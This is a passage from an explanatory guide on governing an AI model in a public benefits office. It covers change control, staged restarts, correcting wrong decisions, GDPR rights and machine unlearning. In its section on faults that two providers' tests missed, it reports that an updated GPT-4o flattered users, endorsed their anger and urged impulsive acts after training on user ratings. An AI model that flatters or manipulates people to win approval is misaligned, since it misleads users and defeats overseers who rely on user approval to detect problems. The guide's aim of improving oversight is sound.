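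Four successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails half the time would pass four drills in a row one time in 16. The office can test the technical part far more often by running a few test applications before opening each week, using the switch, and checking that no requests or payments get through. A switch that fails one time in ten has only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 such tests.

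The weekly test doesn't check whether the people responsible will answer the phone and be willing to give the order to stop. If they fail a full drill, then until they pass a second one, the office should limit the model to cases where a late stop would do little harm.

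## Changing the system and deciding when to restart it

Once the benefits office has stopped the model, someone has to fix the fault before the office can restart the model. Suppose the model has been treating self-employed applicants' turnover as income. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions might fix this, or the office might need a different model.

### What the office can change

The office has five kinds of change to choose from, listed here from the quickest to the slowest:

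| Change | Usual time | What it can repair | What it can break | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and thresholds | Minutes | Too many or too few cases referred to a person | The caseworkers' workload, or the quality of answers | Cases near the threshold, and the number of referrals a day |
| Instructions to the model | An afternoon | A misread form, a fact missing from summaries | Answers on unrelated cases | All 500 archived cases |
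| Reference documents | A day | An outdated benefit rule | Cases under a related rule that now contradicts the new text | Cases on both sides of each changed limit, then the 500 |
| Model version | Weeks | Errors that no instruction removes | Anything, including instructions written for the old version | Everything, including caseworkers' catch rate |
| Retraining | Months | A lasting weakness with one type of case | Accuracy on other types | Everything, on cases left out of the training |

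Retraining adjusts the model's weights with new examples, so with a procured model the office usually has to ask the provider and wait.

Even a small, quick change can do damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two small changes to the company's coding agent in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long pauses made the screen look frozen. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had found nothing wrong, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A benefits office that told its model to be brief might similarly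 get a summary that leaves out an applicant's second income.

Changes in how people oversee the model also count as changes to the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, lists human oversight arrangements among the things that can alter a system's risk. If the office cut each review from three minutes to two, it would have to measure the catch rate again, even if the software stayed the same.

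### Faults that two providers' tests missed

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The standard tests looked good and the few users who tried the update liked it, but no test before release measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well.

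By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

People tend to like flattery, so their approval was a poor way to detect it. The benefits office could make the same mistake by relying on override counts, which would fall if a new model version merely wrote more persuasive summaries.

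Anthropic's faults took longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models:

| Fault | Began in 2025 | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Fix released on 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious coding errors appeared in replies | 25 August | 2 September |
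| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had reported worse answers since early August, but the company could not at first tell these reports from ordinary complaints. It did not open an investigation until late that month. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

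The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. At 0.8%, about 16 of the benefits office's 2,000 daily applications would have gone to the wrong servers. The office's weekly check of 100 archived cases would have included, on average, fewer than one of these. Version pinning would not have helped either, because the model kept its name and weights. Caseworkers therefore need a quick way to report anything odd, and someone has to read the reports together.

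Both companies investigated themselves, so their own reports are the only source for the dates and percentages. But neither company's account makes it look good, and both admit that users noticed problems their tests had missed.

### Change control

*Change control* is a fixed procedure for approving, testing, releasing and recording changes. For the benefits office's new sentence about self-employed income, the first step is to write down which errors the sentence should remove and how often they occur. The office needs this record to judge later whether the change worked.

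Someone other than the change's author then approves it. The approver should see the test results and any doubts from people who tried the change, and write down the reason for overruling any of those doubts. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let such doubts block a release even when the metrics look good.

To test the new sentence, staff run the 500 archived cases with and without it. About 50 of the applicants are self-employed, and the proposals for them should improve. Staff check the other 450 cases for proposals that got worse. Anthropic found its harmful instruction by a similar method, removing lines one at a time and repeating the tests. If several changes will be released together, the office should test each one alone and then the exact combination, because OpenAI's problem appeared only when its changes were combined.

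The office first uses the changed version on a small share of applications. It keeps the whole old version ready to restore, including the model version, instructions, settings and reference documents. Someone should test the rollback before the release, since Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new code during a fault. Restoring the whole old version may not work, because the provider may have retired the old model, and after a rule change in April the old documents contain last year's income limits. In that case, the office has to combine the old instructions with the new documents and test that combination.

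Finally, someone makes a dated entry of what changed and why. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes and did not immediately suspect the one it had made that day. The reason for a change also matters later. In December 2024, the company added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely word. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault. An entry for a workaround should therefore list what to test before anyone removes the workaround.

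In an emergency, the office should skip the tests only to return to a version that has already passed them. Any other change can wait for testing while the office delays its letters and payments.

### Changes approved in advance

If every small change needs full approval, staff will put off useful repairs or make them without reporting them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly avoids this problem for medical devices. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But with a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews specified future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can make them later without a new application.

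FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses the changes' benefits and risks. The current edition (August 2025), summarised on FDA's page for the guidance, keeps these three parts.

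Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy, or accepting images from another make of scanner. The agency recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all must stay within the device's intended use. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer has departed from the plan and probably needs a new application before release. A device changed outside its plan can become illegal to sell. Changing the plan generally requires a new review too, so a manufacturer cannot lower a pass mark after seeing the results.

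The guidance is not binding and concerns medical devices, but the benefits office could copy the method. Its plan might let staff update the income limits each April without a separate approval if the model passes 40 test cases just above and below the new limits and does no worse on the 500. Adding a new type of benefit or letting the model write to applicants would still need full approval.

Advance approval is only as reliable as the tests in the plan. OpenAI's update would probably have passed a plan containing the tests OpenAI used in April 2025, because none of them measured flattery. The benefits office should therefore reopen its plan whenever it finds a fault that the tests missed.

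### When a change makes a new system in EU law

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. A later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's assessed purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. An organisation that makes such a change to someone else's system becomes its provider.

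If the benefits office also used its model to rate caseworkers' performance, the change would almost certainly be a substantial modification, because evaluating employees is a separate high-risk use in Annex III. CERRE considers that a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. Updating the income limits is probably not a substantial modification.

Many ordinary changes fall in between. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer uses the seller's controls to adjust the scoring weights of a hiring system. In another, the seller replaces the underlying language model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. CERRE doesn't give a firm answer on whether either change is a substantial modification, since much depends on which changes the first assessment covered. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification,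 and the Commission was still preparing them in June 2026.

A provider has a reason to describe future changes broadly, so that it can make them without a new assessment. The FDA would review a list of planned changes, but the provider of a benefits system assesses its own system. The office should ask for the list before it signs the contract and question any entry as broad as "model updates".

Retraining can make an organisation the provider of the model as well as the system. Under the Commission's guidelines, this depends on how much computing power the retraining uses. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that few modifications are likely to reach the threshold. An office that retrained an open-weight model on a few thousand old applications would stay far below it.

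A change can do harm even if the law doesn't class it as substantial. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the scores more accurate, but the alarms may get worse because the alarm system's makers tested it with the old scores. If the benefits office's payment software used the model's proposals to flag unusual awards, the office would have to test those flags after every change to the model.

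### Restarting in stages

Suppose the new sentence has passed its test on the archived cases. The office then sends 5% of applications, chosen at random, to the repaired version and the rest to an earlier version that works. The repaired version handles 100 cases a day, or 1,000 in ten working days. In those 1,000 cases, the office should expect 20 errors if the error rate is back at 2% and 50 if it is still 5%.

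The pilot's limit of 3% would allow 30 errors. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would exceed this by chance in only about one test in 80, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time would pass fewer than one test in 500. A model that is wrong exactly 3% of the time would pass slightly more than half the time. Lowering the limit to 20 errors would fail nearly all models with a 3% error rate, but it would also fail a fully repaired model 44% of the time.

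Caseworkers decide all 100 cases by hand without seeing the proposals, which takes 900 extra minutes a day, the work of a little more than two caseworkers. If the repair has failed, the system produces about 30 extra wrong proposals in ten days, compared with 600 if the office had restarted everything at once. The manual decision replaces the proposal, so even those 30 should not reach an applicant.

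Severe errors are harder to rule out because they are rare. Suppose that the office counts a wrongful refusal as severe if the applicant has no other income. By the *rule of three*, if *n* cases contain no severe error, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. For 600 cases the limit is 0.5%, since at that rate the chance of finding none would be

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A rate just under 0.5% would still mean almost ten severe errors in 2,000 applications a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the office would need 6,000 cases without a severe error, which would take 60 working days at this pace.

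The office can do better by checking refusals, the cases where severe errors can happen. If caseworkers check 600 refusals and find no severe error, the limit is again 0.5%, but the model proposes only about 600 refusals a day, so this means up to about three severe errors a day. That is still too many to rely on the test alone, so a second caseworker should read every refusal from the repaired version for the first month after the restart, with overtime if necessary.

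| Stage | Applications a day | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived cases | None | 1 day | The original fault is gone, and no more than 15 of 500 proposals are wrong |
| Small release | 100 | 10 working days | No more than 30 errors in 1,000 cases, and no severe one |
| Wider release | 500 | 5 working days | Fewer than ten errors in each daily sample of 200 |
| Full use | 2,000 | Until the next change | Normal monitoring continues |

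The office should stop the small release at the 31st error instead of waiting for the tenth day. It should also count errors separately for self-employed applicants, who make up only about 100 of the 1,000 cases.

### Pressure to restart, and who decides

A ten-day delay is acceptable while an earlier version handles the other 95%. If no version works, 16 caseworkers can decide 560 applications a day by hand, and another 1,440 join the queue. After ten days, 14,400 people are waiting and the fallback has cost €72,000 at €900 an hour. Some of the pressure to restart early is justified, because the people in the queue need their money.

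The office can run the repaired version on the 560 applications that caseworkers are already deciding each day without the model, keep its proposals hidden, and compare the answers. This provides 1,120 cases in two days, more than the small release does in ten. Cutting the small release to two days would be a poor alternative because it would provide only 200 cases. With the same 3% limit, a model that is still wrong 5% of the time would then pass about one time in eight. Caseworkers handle urgent applications first during a stop, so the office should check that the other types are well represented in the comparison and add archived cases where they are not.

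This comparison can replace most of the small release. Anthropic's first fault depended on where live requests went, so a test on a separate copy of the system could have missed it. The office should still send 5% of live applications through the repaired version for a day or two before sending more through it.

The office should write its restart conditions before a backlog of cases builds up, while nobody is under pressure to loosen them. To restart the system, the responsible manager should need the agreement of one person who gains nothing from an early restart, such as the head of appeals. Whoever repaired the system wants the repair to have worked, and the provider wants its paying customer back, so they supply evidence but have no vote.

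A person who gets blamed only for wrong decisions might keep the model off forever. The head of appeals should therefore see how many people are waiting and how long the most urgent have waited, alongside the error counts. If the two decide to restart with a condition unmet, the dated entry should name the condition, the reason and the day the exception ends. If the repaired version still doesn't meet the condition on that day, the office stops it again.

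## Correcting and deleting wrong outputs, and recording what was done

Restarting a repaired model prevents new errors but doesn't help people who received a wrong letter before the repair. Many of them will never appeal, so the benefits office has to find them itself. The natural order is to identify the period and model versions affected, find the outputs, trace where they went, correct the decisions, tell the people concerned, delete or mark the wrong outputs, and write the error record.

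### Fixing the period

Suppose that on Monday 6 July 2026 the office introduced a new form for self-employed applicants, with turnover in the box where the old form had profit. The model treated turnover as income and began proposing refusals, or awards that were too low. The office decides only 30 randomly chosen cases a day by hand and counts the errors weekly, so the alarm did not sound until Friday 17 July, after ten working days.

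The fault added 60 wrong proposals a day, all for the 200 self-employed applicants, and raised the error rate in their cases from 2% to 32%. To check that it began with the form, a caseworker spends four hours re-deciding 20 self-employed cases from Friday 3 July. If she finds no more than one wrong proposal, the fault had almost certainly not started by then, because an error rate of 32% would produce so few in only about 1 in 200 such samples.

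If nobody knows when a fault began, a reviewer can check a day in the middle of the log, then a day in the middle of whichever half contains the start, and repeat until she finds the day it began. For a log of 130 working days, this takes about seven samples, or 28 hours. It works only if the fault started once and then continued. If the office kept its log for only the legal minimum of six months, it can't search any further back.

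Staff also note which model version, instructions and reference documents were in use. They should check before assuming that the wrong outputs started or stopped with a version change, since Anthropic's server faults in 2025 began and ended while the model's version stayed the same.

### Choosing which cases to check

In ten days the model made 20,000 proposals. At an error rate of 5%, 1,000 of them were wrong. Caseworkers caught 60% of these, so about 400 wrong decisions went out. Deciding all 20,000 applications again at 12 minutes each would take 4,000 hours. This would occupy all 16 caseworkers for more than seven weeks and leave nobody to handle new applications.

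Of the 400 wrong decisions, 240 came from the fault and 160 are ordinary errors that get past caseworkers when the model is working normally. The office can therefore rank cases by risk and start with the self-employed, who make up 2,000 of the 20,000 cases. Checking those 2,000 takes 400 hours and finds 256 wrong decisions, 240 from the fault and 16 ordinary errors.

Staff can also use the repaired model to help rank the cases. They run it on all 20,000 applications and pick out those where its new proposal differs from the decision the office sent. If the repaired model makes only the ordinary errors, its proposals differ from the 240 decisions that the fault made wrong, and from another 240 where caseworkers had corrected an ordinary error that the model repeats. Deciding these 480 cases by hand takes 96 hours.

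| What caseworkers decide again | Cases | Hours | Wrong decisions found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 4,000 | 400 | None |
| All self-employed applicants | 2,000 | 400 | 256 | 144 |
| Cases where the repaired model disagrees with the decision | 480 | 96 | 240 | 160 |
| All self-employed applicants, and disagreements among the rest | 2,216 | 443 | 256 | 144 |

These figures assume that caseworkers make no mistakes and that the office's records list everyone affected as self-employed. The second assumption is risky because an employee who does some freelance work may have filled in the new form too, and a search limited to self-employed applicants would miss her. The repaired model would probably flag her case, so the last option is worth another 43 hours. Relying on the repaired model alone takes less time, but if the repair is incomplete, it will fail to flag some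 of its old mistakes.

None of the cheaper options finds the 144 ordinary errors among the other applicants. Finding them would take another 3,557 hours, or about 25 hours per error. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs €40, finding each error would cost almost €1,000, about what the office assumed a wrong decision costs. A late correction undoes only part of the harm, so the full search is probably not worth the money. But those 144 people have as much right to a correct decision as the others, and the manager should record that she chose not to look for them.

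If each caseworker does two hours of overtime a day, the 443 hours take 14 working days. Refused applicants with no other income should come first.

### Following the error to the applicant

Copies of a wrong summary can end up in several places. The case file contains it, the refusal letter repeats its income figure, and the housing department may have acted on the refusal. The office may also have added the case to the archived applications it uses to test new models, where the wrong decision is treated as correct. For each copy, staff note who has it and whether anyone has acted on it.

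A caseworker then decides the case from the application, without the old summary on her screen. She backdates any award to the day it should have started and looks for later decisions that relied on the first one, such as a demand to repay an earlier benefit.

The letter to the applicant should explain what was wrong and how the AI system contributed, give the new decision and the date of any payment, and tell her how to appeal or claim for losses such as overdraft fees. She should not have to apply again. Some people will have moved because they couldn't pay the rent, so staff should phone those who do not reply. Staff should also tell the housing department and anyone else who received the wrong information.

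In its Robodebt scheme, Australia's government corrected individual errors without looking for others like them. The scheme used a simple automated rule, with no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took annual income from tax records and averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, she had to repay money she had been entitled to.

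From 2017 a tribunal overturned some of these debts, but the government kept using the calculation for everyone else. When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million, which the government had to refund. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and another A$475 million in 2025, which together equal 78% of what it had wrongly collected. The benefits office can avoid repeating this mistake by searching for other decisions with the same fault whenever an appeal succeeds.

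### A completed error record

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, collected NIST's suggestions for managing AI risks in Winters and Fergusson (2023), in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. They include a database of reported errors, with the date, the number of reports, the severity and the response, and a separate database of changes to the system. If the look-back turned out as calculated, the benefits office's record might read:

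| Entry | Record 2026-031 |
|---|---|
| What was wrong | The model read self-employed applicants' turnover as income, so it proposed refusals and awards that were too low |
| Cause | A new form, introduced on 6 July 2026 without a test on the model |
| Period and versions | 6 to 17 July; instructions version 14; model version unchanged; 20 cases from 3 July showed no fault |
| How staff found it | Nine errors in the weekly sample of 150, six of them about self-employed applicants |
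| Search | 20,000 proposals rerun; 2,216 cases decided again by hand, 20 July to 6 August |
| People affected | 256 wrong decisions: 170 refusals and 86 wrong amounts |
| Copies | 256 case files and letters, 31 reports to the housing department, three cases in the test archive |
| Corrections | All 256 decisions replaced and backdated by 7 August; the housing department informed the same day |
| People told | 241 confirmed by 21 August; staff are still trying to reach 15 |
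| Deleted or marked | Wrong summaries removed from working files; one sealed copy of each kept until 31 August 2028; test archive corrected |
| Left undone | About 144 ordinary errors probably remain among 17,784 cases that nobody decided again |
| Prevention | Any change to a form now requires a test on 40 cases |
| Responsible | Search: head of appeals. Corrections: two shift supervisors. Deletion: IT officer. Approved by the responsible manager, 24 August |

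The real record would have a name beside each role. Staff will be most tempted to omit the "Left undone" entry. An auditor can check the other entries by choosing ten of the 256 cases and tracing each from the log to the payment.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires the office to do much of this. Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate, and an organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully. The organisation normally has one month to answer a request. Under Article 19, it must also pass the correction on to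 everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

These rights apply to personal data, and an applicant may also need to use benefit law to change the decision. If the summary lists her income as €3,000 instead of €900, she can have the figure corrected under the GDPR, but she needs a new decision or an appeal to get the money.

A model may also invent statements about an identifiable person. Jansen suggests in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether such a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. On that test, data protection law might not cover a short story about a real politician, but it would cover a summary of a benefits application, because the summary's purpose is to state facts about the applicant.

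How accurate data must be can depend on its use. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), carried out with three provincial regulators, contrasts writing a wedding speech with assessing someone's job or housing application, where a false statement can do serious harm. The regulators tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two older models behind ChatGPT. In one test, the chatbot wrongly said that an academic had taken part in a research project, and repeated the claim when the regulators asked it to confirm. A caseworker therefore can't verify a model's summary by asking the model whether the summary is right.

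### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The best-known attempts to enforce these rights against an AI company come from noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna. It filed its first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* adds that the company said it could block the information on certain prompts but not change it.

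The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. These claims were false, but the reply also contained correct details, such as the number of his children and his home town. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the internet and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system.

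Neither complaint appears to have produced a final decision. Jansen reports that Ireland's data protection authority is now handling the Norwegian one because OpenAI's European establishment is in Ireland. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) suggests the move to Ireland may also have absorbed or frozen several other national investigations. In March 2026 it found only one final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch, a €15 million fine from the Italian authority.

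The Italian decision did address false statements. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists a breach of the accuracy principle among the decision's findings. But the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It held that jurisdiction had passed from Italy to Ireland once OpenAI's Irish establishment gained recognition, but *Establish, Then Escape?* disputes this. The annulment therefore does not mean that invented statements are lawful, and Europe still has no binding answer for someone in Holmen's position.

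The Canadian investigation gives the clearest account of how OpenAI handles correction requests. Staff first check that the information relates to the person asking and that the model does produce it. They may then train the model further to correct the error. If that fails, they add details such as the person's name to a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about those details or displaying them. The regulators accepted that blocking might sometimes be the only workable alternative. However, a person with a common name may get no correction if OpenAI can't tell which John Smith an output is about. OpenAI has since also begun nudging the model to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. The federal commissioner accepted this, together with OpenAI's other measures, as adequate under Canadian federal law.

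### Four places to delete from

"Delete it" can mean four different jobs, depending on where the wrong statement is.

| Where it is | How to remove it | How it can come back |
|---|---|---|
| An output, such as a summary on the screen | Replace it and withdraw any letter based on it | The model generates it again |
| A stored copy in a file, log or mailbox | Delete or seal each copy, including the provider's | Someone restores an old backup |
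| An item in a reference database | Delete the item and update the search index | The software imports the source document again |
| Information inside a trained model | Retrain the model without it; most other methods only suppress it | A reworded question or later training brings it out |

A *reference database* is a collection of documents that the software searches before it sends a question to the model. The benefits office's database contains benefit rules. Suppose it also stored past summaries as examples, including a wrong one about an applicant. The software could retrieve that summary when she next applied, and even a model that works correctly would repeat the error. Deleting the summary takes effect with the next search, if the index no longer contains a copy. Staff can check this by submitting a question that used to retrieve the summary.

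Correcting a wrong summary usually doesn't require changing the model. The model produced the summary from the application and its instructions, and nothing about the applicant enters the weights unless someone uses the proposals for training. If the provider trains on customers' data, a deletion request becomes much harder to fulfil, so the contract should forbid such training.

### Removing information from a trained model

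Researchers call the removal of information from a model *machine unlearning*. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should have a strict meaning. If *D* is the training data and *F* the part to forget, the changed model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from the start on *D* without *F*:

distance(changed model, model retrained without *F*) ≤ τ

Here τ (tau) is the largest difference that the developer will accept. Training involves chance, so developers compare the range of models that each procedure could produce. They can compare the weights or the models' answers to a set of questions. Retraining a large model for every request would be extremely expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts.

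According to Yoon and colleagues, most of the shortcuts aim at something other than removing the data's influence. Some make the unwanted words less likely, some scramble the model's internal response to certain questions, and others overwrite one answer with another or train the model to say "I don't know". Filters leave the model's weights unchanged. All of these can stop a harmful answer from reaching a user, but none proves that the data's influence is gone.

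Tests can miss the difference between a model that has forgotten a fact and one that only withholds it. Many tests count a fact as forgotten if the model no longer gives the expected answer, so a model that refuses every question scores perfectly, even though one that never saw the data would still get some answers partly right from other sources. Yoon and colleagues cite studies that recovered supposedly forgotten content by paraphrasing the questions, asking in other languages or training the model a little further. In a 2025 study they cite, storing the weights as less precise numbers was enough to recover such content.

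*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that knowledge a model seemed to have forgotten when asked single questions often came back in conversation, for example when the model had a chance to correct itself. Stronger unlearning methods held up better, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid rather than by erasing the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies models that recover forgotten material after further training, and concludes that existing methods have fundamental limits. A provider that removes a person's data and then updates the model should therefore repeat the test after the update.

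Strict unlearning would not help Holmen much in any case. Jansen explains that invented statements do not reproduce errors in the training data. If no document ever called Holmen a murderer, there is no *F* to remove. OpenAI could remove the true documents about him, and the model might still invent a crime when someone entered his name. He needs the model to stop making the statement, which Yoon and colleagues would call suppression or editing. This can fail without warning, so it requires repeated tests with different questions.

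### Whether a model contains personal data

Whether a person can legally demand removal from a model's weights depends on whether the weights contain personal data, and European authorities disagree on this. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that they do not. A model splits text into fragments, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training stores only how such fragments relate. The commissioner argues that neither the fragments nor their relations refer to a particular person. Recovering training data usually takes a deliberate attack, which may require disproportionate effort or be illegal. On this view, people can claim correction and erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023.

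The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, was less categorical in December 2024. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* reports that the board addressed when a model counts as anonymous. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities have to judge each case, and the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through ordinary questions must be insignificant. Gibson Dunn's *Unboxing the EDPB's Opinion on AI Models* (2024) criticises the opinion's heavily qualified language, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. *Language models with and without personal data*, from the Swiss law firm VISCHER, also favours a case-by-case answer, based on whether people are reasonably likely to use a prompt that identifies someone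 in a given application.

The case-by-case view is more convincing. Hamburg's argument works for a private person whose name appears in a few documents, but a model can often give a head of government's correct date of birth in reply to a simple question. It makes little difference to that politician that the model stores the date as relations between fragments. The unlearning experiments also count against Hamburg's view, because information that returns after a little unrelated training must have left some trace in the weights.

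The dispute matters less to the benefits office than to its provider. Under either view, the office has to correct the summaries, letters and records it controls. But if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could be responsible for personal data in the weights under the EDPB's approach, though not under Hamburg's.

### Keeping evidence without keeping the error in use

The office must remove wrong statements about people and be able to prove what it did. *Using an AI system in production* (2022), a checklist from the French data protection authority (CNIL), asks whether the organisation can use its logs to explain a particular past decision, whether the logs contain only what that explanation needs, and whether the organisation keeps them for a justified period. In British Columbia and Quebec, companies must by law keep personal information for at least a year if they used it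 to make a decision about someone.

The office can resolve most of the conflict by separating the records caseworkers use from those it only stores. A caseworker who opens the file should see the corrected income, with a note that the office replaced an earlier figure on 7 August. The wrong summary and the original letter go into a sealed copy that only the head of appeals and one IT officer can open, and the software logs every access. The error record contains case numbers and the type of error, but it should not repeat a defamatory statement, because that would spread it.

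The GDPR allows this arrangement. Article 18 lets a person have data restricted while the organisation checks its accuracy, so the organisation may store it but generally not use it. The right to erasure has exceptions for data needed to carry out a public task, to meet a legal duty under EU or national law, or to deal with legal claims. If an applicant asks for the wrong summary to be erased, the office can remove it from the working file and explain that a sealed copy will remain until she can no longer appeal or sue. Once that date passes, the software should delete the copy automatically, because the exceptions are not meant for data kept "just in case".

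A court can override the deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and on 13 May 2025 the court ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted, normally within 30 days. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), calling the order sweeping and unprecedented and arguing that it overrode users' privacy decisions.

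According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team version and most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores inputs and outputs. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system open only to a small, audited legal and security team, much like the benefits office's sealed copies. On whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not fit its privacy standards. The GDPR's exception for legal duties does not clearly cover an American court order.

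OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

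A benefits office that used the API without zero retention could therefore have told applicants in good faith that the provider would delete their data within 30 days, and been wrong for more than four months. The office should ask for zero retention before it sends any applications. The provider will then have no copy, so the office will depend entirely on its own log for any look-back.

If a court orders the office itself to preserve data, the IT officer should suspend deletion only for the records the order covers, move them to sealed storage, and note the date and the reason. Somebody also has to check every few months whether the order still applies. Otherwise the office may keep thousands of wrong statements about people long after the case ends.

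## Taking the system out of service

The benefits office has to keep some of its sealed records until August 2028, and by then it will probably have stopped using the model that produced them. Withdrawal permanently ends the use of a system, but applicants can still appeal its decisions afterwards, and copies of their data can survive in places that nobody remembers.

### Reasons to withdraw

How long the manager has to prepare depends on why the system is going:

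| Reason | Example in the benefits office | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps missing its limits | Two repairs fail, and errors stay above 3% | As long as the fallback can cope |
| The purpose disappears | Parliament replaces the benefit with an automatic payment | Until the new law starts |
| The supplier leaves | The provider retires the model or goes bankrupt | About six months, or none in a bankruptcy |
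| A legal order | A court or regulator forbids the use | Possibly none |
| A better replacement | Another model makes half as many errors | The office chooses |

After a stop, staff keep the keys, settings and old version ready because they expect to restart the system, but when they withdraw it, they destroy the means of restarting. A system that stays stopped for months is a risk because its passwords still work and nobody is watching it. Amsterdam took about a year to end its welfare project after shelving the pilot. The benefits office could limit stops to 60 working days, after which the responsible manager must either approve a dated repair plan or withdraw the system.

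### Planning, and moving the work

Statements 40 to 42 of the Australian government's technical standard cover withdrawing a system from service. They apply to the entire production system and aim to prevent unauthorised access and data breaches, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*. Planning starts before the system is in use, because the agency requires a plan for archiving and destroying data at the data stage.

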